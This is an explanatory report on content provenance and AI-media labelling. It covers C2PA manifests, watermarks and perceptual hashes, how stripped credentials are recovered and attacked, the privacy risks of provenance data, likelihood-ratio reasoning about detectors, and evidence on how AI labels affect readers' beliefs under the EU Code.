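Young and colleagues warn that the law's wording may unintentionally let camera manufacturers argue that they already comply. The law refers to data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. C2PA's signed manifests are meant to fit this description, but so may Exif and IPTC metadata, which have been standards for decades and carry no signature. Cameras already write their model and the time of capture into Exif fields.

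This would matter most when someone alters the data. Suppose the driver's door was crushed in March and he bought his insurance in May. He can change the date in the Exif data to June in seconds, without breaking a signature. Software that shows only signed provenance would display nothing, so the insurer would know to ask further questions. But if a website treats Exif data as provenance because the law's wording seems to include it, the false date would appear to have the backing of an official scheme.

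The platform duties that begin in 2027 contain a partial safeguard. Large platforms must display data that "reliably indicates" that a capture device recorded the content, and a court could decide that an unsigned field anyone can edit is not reliable. Requiring a signature would be simpler, but even that would not address the problem seen with the Z6III, since the phrase about widely adopted specifications does not distinguish a signature from a secure enclave from one made by a device that its owner can easily manipulate. The looser wording does keep costs down for makers of cheap devices.

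### Authenticating real recordings instead of marking synthetic ones

Kherraz argues that policymakers should have started with signing real recordings rather than marking AI output. A scheme for marking AI output works only if nearly every AI developer joins it, and anyone can run an open model without a mark. Real photographs, sound and video all pass through a physical sensor. Comparatively few companies make these sensors and cameras, so governments could regulate them more easily than every AI model. Signing recordings at capture would also help against forgeries made without AI, and a signed date and location would expose old pictures of one war recirculated as news from another.

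Signing also changes what an attacker has to do. A fraudster can pass off an AI picture as real by removing its watermark, and removal is the attack watermarks resist least well. Where photographs are expected to carry signatures, he has to forge one or get a camera to sign the fake, and removing the signature from an honest photograph gains him nothing. Cryptography is good at preventing forgery as long as the hardware is secure. Young and colleagues argue that a signature on the original file is also the only trustworthy protection against people who dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated.

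Kherraz cites Blu-ray as a precedent. Its licensing body requires security measures in every player and can revoke the keys of a compromised one. The comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because a Blu-ray player is useless without licensed keys, whereas a camera can take pictures without them. Blu-ray's protection was also not especially secure. Hackers recovered keys within a year of the first discs going on sale. Governments would have to apply the pressure that came from encrypted films in Blu-ray's case, and so far California requires only that users have the option.

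He also expects manufacturers to embrace signing because it gives people a reason to buy a camera now that AI can generate images. Some have, but they charge extra for it. When Sony opened its service to individual photographers in December 2026, Brecher's *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* reported that the company was selling proof of authenticity through two subscriptions, and only for selected models. A news agency can afford to subscribe, but the driver with a crushed door is unlikely to have done so before the accident.

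Signing can expose the photographer too. If a camera has one key, anyone can link all the pictures it has signed, so a journalist who publishes holiday photographs and an anonymous picture of a massacre with the same camera may have identified herself. Sharing a key among many cameras protects her privacy but repeats Canon's mistake, because one compromised camera then discredits all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each device its own set of keys and have it pick one at random for each picture. With 100 keys and 1,000 published pictures, others could still link the pictures in groups of about ten. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new key for every picture.

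Phones also raise the question of what counts as a real recording. Kherraz's preferred design signs the data as it leaves the sensor, but the phone's computational photography then changes the picture, which breaks the signature. If the phone signs the finished picture instead, the signature also covers anything its software has added. An insurer would want to know whether the software only reduced noise or redrew part of the door.

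The most serious objection is that signing may make people distrust footage from those who can't sign. Most of the world's phones and cameras do not produce secure credentials, and the people with the oldest devices often live where abuses most need recording. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may grow more sceptical of unsigned media as signed media become common. They note that formal provenance tools may not be available to ordinary citizens recording human rights abuses, and ask the industry to research displays and public education that would keep such footage from being dismissed. An insurer that receives an unsigned photograph can send someone to look at the car, but a bystander who filmed a killing on an old phone can't film it again, and the officials responsible could cite the missing signature as a reason to doubt the video.

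## Recovering credentials after metadata is stripped

Suppose an honest driver's phone signs its photographs, and she sends her insurer a picture of her crushed door through a messaging app. Many apps and platforms drop metadata, so the picture arrives without its manifest. If the phone's maker or another service kept a copy of the manifest, the insurer could still use it, but would need a way to use the picture to find the right manifest and confirm that the two belong together.

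### Why an exact hash breaks

A phone that signs a photo computes a cryptographic hash from the bytes of the file. If the owner sends the photo to an insurer through a messaging app, the app may compress it again, which changes most of the bytes but nothing a person would notice. The insurer's software then detects a hash mismatch, just as it would if someone had edited a dent into the picture of a car. Starting in the 1990s, researchers looked for checks that would pass after compression but fail after that kind of edit.

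A semi-fragile watermark is meant to survive ordinary processing but break wherever someone changes the content. Around 2000, Ching-Yung Lin and Shih-Fu Chang of Columbia University based such watermarks on the fact that JPEG compression never reverses the order of two coefficients in the same position in different blocks. Compression divides both by the same step size and rounds the results, so they can become equal, but the larger one never becomes the smaller. For example, if the coefficients are 43 and 37, a step of 5 turns them into 9 and 7, and a step of 10 turns both into 4.

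The order of many such pairs gives a description of the picture that survives compression, and software can hide this description in the picture itself. If someone repaints the door, some pairs there swap order, which shows where the change is. Cropping or resizing moves the blocks and defeats this version. A more general difficulty is that the designer has to decide in advance which changes are harmless. Brightening a dark photograph alters every pixel and may be honest, while turning a 3 into an 8 on a licence plate alters very few.

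### A small perceptual hash

A perceptual hash also describes the picture's content, but the description goes into a database and the picture stays as it is. In one simple method, software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey cells and moves along each row, writing 1 if the next cell is brighter and 0 if it isn't. A grid of five columns and three rows gives 12 bits:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Bits that differ from the original |
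|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, brightness | 200, 180, 190, 120, 130 | 90, 140, 60, 61, 150 | 40, 70, 110, 100, 50 | |
| Original, bits | 0101 | 1011 | 1100 | |
| Copy, brightness | 211, 190, 199, 131, 140 | 101, 150, 72, 71, 161 | 50, 81, 120, 111, 60 | |
| Copy, bits | 0101 | 1001 | 1100 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture, bits | 1110 | 1010 | 0101 | 6 |

Brightening and recompressing the copy changed all 15 values, but only one comparison came out differently, between two cells that were almost equal. An unrelated picture differs in about half the bits.

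Systems that match pictures by perceptual hash often use 64-bit hashes and count two pictures as a match if no more than about 10 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated pictures agreed by chance, about one pair in 100 million would match, so a search of a database with ten billion entries would return about 100 false matches. The real rate is probably higher, because many pictures share a layout, such as a bright face against a dark wall.

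An opponent can also produce false matches on purpose. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to use a hash function called NeuralHash to check photographs for known child abuse images. Within two weeks, developers had extracted the function from Apple's software and made two different pictures with the same hash. Apple said its system would include further checks, but later abandoned the plan.

### Where hash matching works

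Perceptual hashing has nonetheless been one of the field's practical successes. Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images, and many large platforms now use it or something similar. YouTube's Content ID finds copies of copyrighted material for its owners. In the first half of 2021 it produced more than 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of those disputes, so at least two million claims were wrong or unjustified. Some of these involved permitted uses or mistaken ownership rather than false matches. Many other uploaders with a good case may never have filed a dispute.

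Both systems look for material that someone has already chosen as worth finding. They don't need the uploader's cooperation, and people can review doubtful matches. A provenance database, by contrast, would have to include every picture as soon as a camera or AI system made it. Young and colleagues also point out that the method can't find a single component, such as a door, shared by two otherwise different pictures.

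### JPSEC and JPEG Trust

Standards bodies tried to protect images inside the file format well before C2PA. JPEG 2000, a successor to the ordinary JPEG, stores a small version of the picture first and then adds detail in layers. A server can shrink the picture by cutting off the later layers, without compressing it again. JPEG 2000 Security (JPSEC), which became an international standard in 2007, let a publisher encrypt or sign chosen parts of a picture separately, so the signature on the small version could remain valid after a server removed the rest. It also distinguished checks on the exact data from checks on the visible content, and semi-fragile marks rely on the same distinction.

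JPSEC seems to have had little use outside research. The main commercial use of JPEG 2000 is digital cinema, where protection matters a great deal, but the studios' 2005 specification encrypts the pictures at the level of the surrounding file instead of using JPSEC. Safari was the only major web browser that displayed JPEG 2000, so most publishers would have had to convert a protected picture to an ordinary JPEG before putting it online, which would have removed the protection.

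The same committee's JPEG Trust, whose first part appeared in 2025, builds on C2PA's manifests rather than tying protection to one unpopular format. C2PA stores those manifests in a container format that the JPEG committee developed. JPEG Trust adds a way for users to set their own conditions. For example, an insurer could write a profile that requires a camera's signature and no generative edits, and software would report how far a picture meets it. Such a profile is of little use once the manifest has been stripped, so JPEG Trust still needs a way to recover it.

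### How C2PA finds a lost manifest

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the coalition's technical specification, calls the exact hash a "hard binding", and every standard manifest needs one. A soft binding is a watermark or perceptual hash that leads back to the manifest. With a watermark, recovery works like this:

1. Before publication, the photographer's software hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in an online registry, which C2PA calls a manifest repository.
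2. A platform removes the manifest from the file.
3. The viewer's software reads the identifier from the picture and sends it to a registry.
4. The registry returns the matching manifest.
5. The software checks the manifest's signature and compares its exact hash with a new hash of the file.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), an evidence review, argues that a watermark and a manifest are most useful together when the watermark restores the link to the manifest's fuller record, and less useful when it repeats the same information.

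The viewer can also search with a perceptual hash or by uploading the whole picture. C2PA published a standard format for these queries in May 2025. Several pictures can share a hash, so by default a registry may return up to ten candidates. One working example, Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, uses the identifier in a watermark called TrustMark to look up manifests that Adobe holds.

Recovery can expose a forgery. If someone replaces a photojournalist's manifest with a false one but leaves her watermark in place, the registry still returns the original. However, C2PA also describes an attacker who removes the manifest, destroys the watermark, adds a new one and registers a false history under it. The registry then works as designed and returns the false history. The viewer can judge it only by the signer's name, which doesn't help someone who has heard of neither signer.

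Someone could also move a genuine watermark to another picture. To detect this, C2PA suggests storing a perceptual hash in the manifest and comparing it with the picture being checked. Watermarking researchers proposed a similar remedy for copied marks, but C2PA's version keeps the hash in the registry, so it doesn't take up space in the watermark.

Even the exact hash may not cover the whole file. A file can't contain a hash of itself, so the signer leaves the manifest out of the calculation. Since version 2.2, the specification has also allowed signers to leave out ordinary metadata sections. If a signer leaves out the Exif data, someone can change the date in it and the hash will still match. C2PA has checking software report these extra exclusions rather than treat them as a failure. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*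 that C2PA's specifications fall short.

### Sixty outcomes and two routes

The Microsoft study tested how well these layers support one another. Young and colleagues assumed the best conditions, in which an AI service had made and signed a picture in a secure data centre, and a database linked the picture, its watermark and its perceptual hash. The manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and hash checks have five each. Of the 75 combinations, the researchers list 60 as possible outcomes of attacks and errors.

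Only 20 of the 60 combinations give high confidence. In 16 of these, the manifest is still attached and its exact hash matches. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches. Of the remaining 40 combinations, 28 give low or very low confidence, and 12 don't support any claim about the picture's origin.

Recovering credentials through a watermark also requires an exact hash match, so it works only if a platform has removed the manifest and left the picture data unchanged. The driver's messaging app recompressed her photograph. The watermark may well lead the insurer to the right manifest, but the hash will differ, and Young and colleagues would classify the result as low confidence. If the picture data has not changed, a registry could in principle find the manifest by its exact hash without a watermark. In practice, soft bindings are therefore needed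 most for files that can't pass the hash check.

One of C2PA's examples conflicts with Microsoft's suggestion that public tools show only high-confidence results. In the example, someone spreads a screenshot of an AI picture of a flooded monument as news, and a browser recovers the manifest and warns viewers that AI made the picture. No screenshot would pass the exact check, so a tool that followed Microsoft's advice would withhold this warning.

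Both positions have merit. A changed copy might contain an important edit, and a viewer could take the old manifest as proof that the copy is authentic. But the recovered manifest often contains a signed thumbnail, which the insurer can compare with the picture by eye. If both show the same dent in the same door, recompression is a likely reason for the mismatch. Neither a watermark alone nor an exact hash provides that evidence. A semi-fragile watermark might automate part of the comparison, but C2PA's specification has no separate category for one.

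The study rules out perceptual hashes for high-confidence results, partly because a small but important edit may leave the hash unchanged. A person also has to review possible matches. Storing one hash per image is cheap, but storing hashes for every frame of a video, or thumbnails for the reviewers, costs far more. A company that wants to replace a weak hash function may be unable to convert its old database.

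One of their ratings looks too strict. If a perceptual hash leads to a manifest whose exact hash matches the file, they call this a "possible match" and give it the lowest confidence, but they give the highest confidence if a watermark leads to the same manifest. They attribute their confidence to the signature and the exact hash, and neither depends on how the software found the manifest. The only reason they give for the lower rating is that the result depends on how finely the perceptual hash distinguishes pictures. The low rating is much better justified for files that have changed.

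### Fingerprinting and logging in the EU Code

The final EU Code dropped the first draft's fallback duty to keep perceptual hashes or logs "where necessary". According to WSGR Data Advisor, hashes and logs are now an optional third method in addition to the other two. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ says that, under the Code, hashes are better suited to audio and images, and logs to text.

For pictures, Microsoft's findings support the change more strongly if the aim is to provide proof than if it is to provide a fallback, because Young and colleagues still want investigators to have access to weaker signals. They also suggest combining all three methods where the risk of abuse is high.

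The research gave a better reason to keep the duty for text. A thorough paraphrase can leave plain text with no mark. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues proposed that a provider store everything its model writes and search the store for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. With 15 million stored passages, their method detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. Text watermarks perform much worse against paraphrasing, though a large provider would have to search a far larger store.

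Such a store would also contain letters, medical questions and anything else people had asked a chatbot to write. The drafters therefore had good reason not to require every signatory to keep one, however useful it might be for detection.

### The precedent of printer dots

Colour laser printers already pose the risk that an authentication mark will identify a person. Many print a grid of tiny yellow dots on every page that is nearly invisible without magnification or blue light. Manufacturers added the dots to help governments trace counterfeit money, and didn't tell most customers. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one Xerox series and found that it encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

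The dots became widely known in 2017, when the news site The Intercept published a leaked document from the US National Security Agency. Outside researchers read the date, time and serial number from the published scan. Reality Winner, a contractor, later went to prison for the leak. Investigators may have identified her without the dots. According to the FBI's affidavit, they checked who had printed the document and found that she had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. Still, the scan exposed information that neither she nor the journalists had meant to reveal.

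The next year, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden examined pages from 141 printers and released free software that masks the code by adding more dots. They presented this work at the successor to the Information Hiding Workshop, so the watermarking community knew the problem well.

Content Credentials differ from the dots in that the specification is public, the system is meant to be voluntary, and a manifest need not name anyone. But manifests can hold far more than a serial number, and software can search millions of them. Soft bindings also make deleting a picture's metadata a less reliable way for a photographer to stay anonymous, because a durable watermark may lead anyone who reads it back to the copy of that metadata in the registry.

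### Who can see the record

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report the human rights organisation launched in July 2026, describes seven scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is on an advanced page she has never opened. When she sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file contains her name.

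Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario in which a human rights organisation removes its identity from footage of a war zone, but the manifest still shows which software made the file. The organisation has also published signed work made with the same software. Few others in the region use it, so a government can work out who was filming.

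Depending on the software, looking up a picture can also reveal to a registry the viewer's internet address, approximate location and which picture is being checked. C2PA's query format affects how much is disclosed. A program that reads the watermark on the viewer's own device has to send only an identifier, whereas an upload sends the whole picture, which for an insurer might show a customer's injury. A program that asks several registries in turn discloses the query to each of them.

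The scenarios are fictional but rest on plausible settings and known features of the standard, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. WITNESS supports provenance technology but argues that technical standards can't prevent these harms without rules on how organisations use them. For example, a government could require journalists to register before their work may carry credentials, without changing the specification.

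Kaye and Dixon (2025) reached a similar view in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. They examined how commercial and government identity systems can connect to C2PA and warned that companies building products on the standard could override its privacy guidance.

C2PA has acknowledged the problem. *Due Diligence Actions*, part of the C2PA harms assessment led by WITNESS, warns that governments could misuse registries to track content and restrict political speech. In C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, most of the ratings for surveillance based on aggregated data are "High". C2PA advises registry operators to let creators redact or remove manifests, or choose which ones the public can query. This would help the filmmaker if she noticed her mistake before anyone copied the record.

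These protections are mostly advice, which is their weakness. An early version of the specification described creators as always having control over whether a file includes provenance data. In version 2.2, implementers are only "strongly encouraged" to give them that control. The newer wording is more accurate, because a standards body can't stop a camera maker or a government from removing the choice, but it is also a weaker commitment.

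Better cryptography can solve part of the problem. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. For instance, a photographer could show that she works for a known news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, deals only with the signer's identity, so the picture's location or the software's name could still give her away.

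The EU Code addresses one of the campaigners' concerns. *Privacy-First Transparency*, WITNESS's response to the first draft, asked that marks and provenance data contain no personal information by default, and warned that persistent identifiers could allow profiling even without a name. According to PLMJ, the final Code recommends additional metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. That should keep a user's name out of the additional metadata, but a unique number in a watermark can still become personal data once a registry links it to an account.

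## What a mark or its absence is evidence of

An insurer that runs a driver's claim photo through an AI company's detector learns whether the detector found a watermark, but not whether the driver is lying. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty with DNA, glass fragments and sensor noise, and many express the weight of a finding as a likelihood ratio.

### Two explanations and a ratio

The ratio compares how probable the finding would be under two competing explanations:

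LR = probability of the finding under explanation 1 ÷ probability of the finding under explanation 2

An examiner who matches a photo to a suspected camera could calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if that camera took the photo divided by the probability if another camera did. In the 2009 Flickr test, these probabilities were 97.62% and 0.0024%, so the ratio is about 41,000. For the iPhone 11 Pro, Iuliani and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 8.5% in 2020, so the ratio can't reach 12. A ratio of 1 means that the finding doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, and a ratio below 1 supports the explanation that another camera took the photo.

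A conclusion also depends on how likely each explanation was before the test. The examiner usually can't judge that, because it depends on facts such as who had the phone that day. The court or the insurer supplies these starting odds and multiplies them by the ratio. Keeping the odds separate from the ratio guards against a common mistake. If an innocent person's camera would match once in 42,000 comparisons, the chance that the owner is innocent isn't necessarily one in 42,000.

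In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended that examiners use likelihood ratios and told them to state at least two competing propositions. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at NIST, objected in 2017 that a single ratio can hide the examiner's modelling choices. They wanted courts to see how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. This objection is serious for AI images because error rates measured on one generator or phone often don't hold for another.

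The choice of which explanations to compare matters as much as the error rates. A watermark in the claim photo is very strong evidence that the company's system processed the file. But it barely helps the insurer tell whether AI invented the dent or an honest driver used an AI tool to erase a speck of dirt. Either would leave the mark, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### A million images and two tests

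Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1% are synthetic. A learned detector catches 95% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. Most detectors have done worse on media already in circulation. A second test checks for an invisible watermark, which was added to 40% of the synthetic images and survives in 90% of those. This test wrongly flags one real image in a million.

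| | Learned detector | Watermark detector |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images flagged, out of 10,000 | 9,500 | 3,600 |
| Real photographs flagged, out of 990,000 | 19,800 | about 1 |
| Chance that a flagged image is synthetic | 32% | over 99.9% |
| Chance that an unflagged image is synthetic | 0.05% | 0.64% |

About two thirds of the learned detector's 29,300 flags fall on real photographs, because real photographs far outnumber fakes. The watermark detector finds far fewer fakes, but its flags are almost always right. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 from the learned detector (95% ÷ 2%) and 360,000 from the watermark detector (36% ÷ 0.0001%).

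A negative result from the learned detector is stronger evidence that an image is not synthetic than a missing watermark is. It cuts the chance that the image is synthetic from 1% to 0.05%, while a missing watermark cuts it only to 0.64%. The likelihood ratio for a missing watermark is 0.64, not far from 1, mainly because 60% of the synthetic images never had a mark.

A provider cannot find the 60% figure by testing its own detector, because the figure depends on which generators people use. It would also be different for fraud. If dishonest drivers choose generators that add no mark, so that only 5% of their fakes carry one, the ratio for a missing mark rises to about 0.96 and the insurer learns almost nothing from the mark's absence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", and the same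 is nearly true of a watermark.

These probabilities also depend on how common synthetic photos are among those tested. Suppose the insurer tests only claims that its staff already find suspicious, and a fifth of those photos are synthetic. A photo flagged by the learned detector then has a 92% chance of being synthetic, and a photo with no watermark has a 14% chance.

The probability a detector reports depends partly on the share of fakes in its training data. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of real and fake images, so a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an image is fake in a collection where half the images are fake. Where 1% are fake, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

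Watermark detectors usually calculate a p-value, the probability that unmarked content would produce a signal at least as strong as the one detected. People can easily misread this as the probability that a person made the content. Daniel Susser, John Thickstun and Gili Vidan of Cornell University discuss such errors in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. They imagine a professor who hears that an essay is 68% likely to contain AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. Plagiarism checks rarely involve the lawyers, opposing experts and judge who would put such a number in context in court.

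### Four questions behind one label

Someone who sees an AI label on a picture may take it to show whether anyone used AI, whether anyone altered the content, whether the picture is misleading, or who vouches for it. The answers to these questions can differ for the same picture.

| Picture of a crushed door | AI used? | Content altered? | Misleading? | Who vouches for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
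| Real photo, speck of dirt erased with an AI tool | Yes | Slightly | No | The AI company, for the edit |
| Real photo, dent painted in by hand | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Real photo from March, submitted for an accident in June | No | No | Yes | The phone's maker, for the capture |
| AI illustration in the insurer's brochure | Yes | No original to alter | No, if readers know what it is | The insurer |

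The first and last pictures would carry an AI label even though they deceive nobody, while the two fraudulent pictures would have no label. A signed capture date could expose the photo from March, but only if the insurer compares the date with the claim.

Old or unrelated photographs with false captions are also a familiar problem in news. Signing doesn't solve it, because valid credentials don't verify the event shown, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes. Even the answer to the fourth question may be unreliable. Golaszewski and colleagues formally analyzed C2PA's protocols and advise against relying on them yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

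A label can easily conflate the first two questions. In 2024, Meta changed its labeling policy after users complained that real photographs retouched with AI tools got the same label as pictures generated entirely by AI.

### What readers conclude from a label

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) separates the origin of an image from the truth of the claim posted with it. The study surveyed 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the EU. Each person judged 24 social media posts, 12 with AI-generated images and 12 with human-made ones, and half the claims in each group were true. The posts included a real photograph with a false story about an unknown species at Chernobyl, and an AI image with a true report that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series.

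One group saw posts with no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last saw posts of which a third were labelled wrongly. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less willing to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. The researchers had hoped that labels might make people think harder about every post, but people seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true.

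There is now direct evidence that labelling some content as AI-generated can make unlabelled misinformation more credible. Researchers had already found this with fact-checkers' warnings, where it is called the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. An old photograph with a false caption would carry no AI label, so it could be more persuasive on a platform that labels AI images well.

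The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. The participants knew they were looking for false claims, and half the posts were false, a far higher share than in most feeds. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, the category of interest, on fact-checking sites, so they created most of these posts by changing the captions on false ones.

Experiments on text have had less consistent results. Some found that an AI label lowers perceived accuracy, and others found no significant effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that part of the disagreement comes from experiments using volunteers from online panels. It tested a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label and half of whom saw one without. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy but otherwise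 had limited effects.

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it, which gives honest creators a reason not to. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, that found this effect whether or not people already suspected AI use. A creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) said they had not disclosed using AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, partly because they feared readers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

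LeeYouk and Karahalios built a feed in which creators could give more detail about an edited picture by marking the altered parts, stating their purpose and attaching the source image. They tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers used the extra information and became more aware of partial edits, but those who liked the disclosure didn't consistently trust what the picture showed. That may be the right reaction, because how someone made a picture is weak evidence of whether the event took place. The sample is too small to measure an effect.

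A news experiment they cite found a similar gap between what people want and how they respond. Readers preferred detailed disclosures of AI use, which led them to check sources more often but also reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe. Another experiment in their review compared labels that state a picture's origin with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings did more to discourage sharing. However, a warning addresses the third of the four questions, which no watermark detector can answer.

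### Confidence and icons in the EU Code

The final EU Code (Bontcheva and colleagues) says that the purpose of a visible label is to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. Results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that many readers will use the label to judge trustworthiness anyway.

The drafters asked for less information about uncertainty in each version. In the first draft, according to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, they expected providers to return confidence scores. In the second, they asked for "an indication of the confidence in the correctness" of a detection result, as far as technically feasible. They dropped the request from the final text, which lets signatories report what proportion of the content AI produced and encourages them not to show detailed results to users who might find them confusing.

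Dropping a confidence figure made sense because the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common synthetic images are among the files people submit, and the provider doesn't know whether a file came from a random feed or a fraud investigation. Members of the public would probably read "95% confidence" as the chance that the picture is fake, but it could mean many things.

The two error rates would have been a better replacement, because the insurer could have used them to calculate a likelihood ratio. But the final Code doesn't require companies to show any error rate to people who use the detector, and what it calls an "error rate" can leave out missed marks. Signatories must let users download a signed record of each result, with a hash of the file, the name of the tool and the time. An insurer can use this record to prove in court that a detector found no mark, but the record doesn't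 have to include anything that would help the court decide how much weight to give that result.

Under the Code, people should also be able to understand detection results, but it sets no measure of understanding. Companies "may" test their displays on a panel of users. Making these tests optional was a weak choice, given how readers behaved in the experiments.

The drafters had more evidence on visible labels and used some of it. According to Freshfields, the first draft required professional users of AI to sort deepfakes and published text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The drafters had dropped these categories by the second draft. They would have been hard to apply, since "assisted" could cover both a colour correction and a new face. But the final Code brought the distinction back as an option, with three free icons that read "AI + GENERATED", "AI + MODIFIED" and "AI".

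The Commission tested several icon designs on people in a number of member states. People noticed all of them, but found the versions with a word such as "modified" significantly clearer and easier to notice. The Code gives no sample size or effect size, but says the study will be published. It also doesn't mention any test of how people judged pictures without an icon, where Höltervennhoff and colleagues found one of the main side effects.

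The drafters only partly followed the result. They provide icons with the clearer wording, but they require only the acronym "AI" and merely encourage the additional word. If both pictures count as deepfakes, a newspaper that brightens a face with AI could use the same basic icon as one that fabricates a picture of a riot. A task force may later add a second layer that users can open to see what AI changed. According to the second draft, research pointed to "promising effects on trustworthiness" from such a layer. The experiments that LeeYouk and Karahalios ran and reviewed give less reason for optimism, although a layer that outlines the edited area would at least answer the second question.

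### Measuring a medium instead of a picture

Susser, Thickstun and Vidan suggest that a platform or university could also use watermarks to estimate how much of its content is synthetic, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to learn how far a disease has spread in a city without testing each resident. A university that found AI text in a large share of its essays could change how it sets exams instead of accusing individual students.

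The arithmetic supports the idea. If a test's error rates are known, the synthetic share of a collection is

share = (fraction flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (fraction of synthetic items caught − false positive rate)

In the million images, the learned detector flagged 2.93%. The formula gives (2.93 − 2) ÷ (95 − 2), which is exactly 1%, even though two thirds of the individual flags were wrong. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. If the true rate were 2.5%, the same flags would imply a share of less than 0.5%. A watermark is much less vulnerable to this error because its false positive rate is close to zero.

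Weak marks can also be useful when many posts are analyzed together. Suppose a text watermark raises the share of "green" tokens from 50% to 60%, and 1% of a million 50-token posts carry it. Nobody could reliably identify a marked post, but across all 50 million tokens the green share rises to 50.1%, about 14 standard deviations above chance. This assumes that unmarked text has a green share of exactly 50%. People repeat the same phrases, and if the popular ones happened to contain slightly more green tokens, unmarked text could produce the same excess.

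Susser and colleagues argue that watermark detection is "largely calibrated by construction", unlike wastewater testing, because the provider controls both the mark and the detector. This is true of one provider's own output before anyone processes it, but not of the share of all synthetic content that carries a mark. In the million images, 0.36% had a detectable mark. To estimate from this that 1% of the images were synthetic, the analyst has to know that 40% of synthetic images start with a mark. If 20% did, the estimate would be 2%, and if 60% did, it would be about 0.7%.

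Someone could estimate the proportion of synthetic images that carry marks, here 40%, by establishing the true origin of a random sample of images. If 1% of images are synthetic, finding 100 of them would take about 10,000 checks. Those checks would already give the synthetic share to within about 0.2 percentage points, without any watermark. People could then use the watermark to track changes in that share with little extra work, as long as the proportion of synthetic images with marks stayed the same.

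The proportion of AI images that carry a mark will probably change. The EU's marking duty now covers older AI systems too, so more generators should be adding marks. If the proportion rose from 40% to 60% while the number of AI images posted stayed the same, detections would rise by half, and an analyst who didn't adjust for this would wrongly report a surge in AI images.

Susser and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also needs a critical mass of marked output and a representative sample of the medium. They expect a few large providers to produce enough marked output. This is plausible, since the 38% of image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues found using marks probably produce more than 38% of the images. The sample has to come from the platform, but the EU Code gives researchers unlimited use of detectors without any right to the content they would need to test.

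They also expect fewer people to remove marks if nobody uses them to punish individuals. The law makes this hard to arrange, because platforms and insurers will use the same marks to judge individual pictures. If a driver removes a watermark from a picture to deceive an insurer, the count will also miss that picture.

The method is more reliable for a narrower question, such as how much of a platform's content came from the platform's own image generator. The company can mark every image the generator makes, test how many marks survive its own processing, and sample from all the content on the platform. It would need the total number of synthetic images only to draw conclusions about images from other generators.

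## How research reached the standard-setters and legislators

Researchers had described cameras that sign their images, copied watermarks and attacks that use public detectors long before anyone wrote a rule about AI media. A few of them later helped design the systems now in use. Their role is best documented for C2PA, the industry standard, because its two predecessors published their designs and named the designers.

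### Two projects that became C2PA

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in November 2019 to let artists and photographers attach their names and an editing history to their work, according to the encyclopedia article *Content Authenticity Initiative*. Microsoft was meanwhile building a prototype for news organisations, and it joined the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times in Project Origin. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype, in which a publisher signs a manifest for each video, and a browser looks up the manifest and shows the viewer a green tick.

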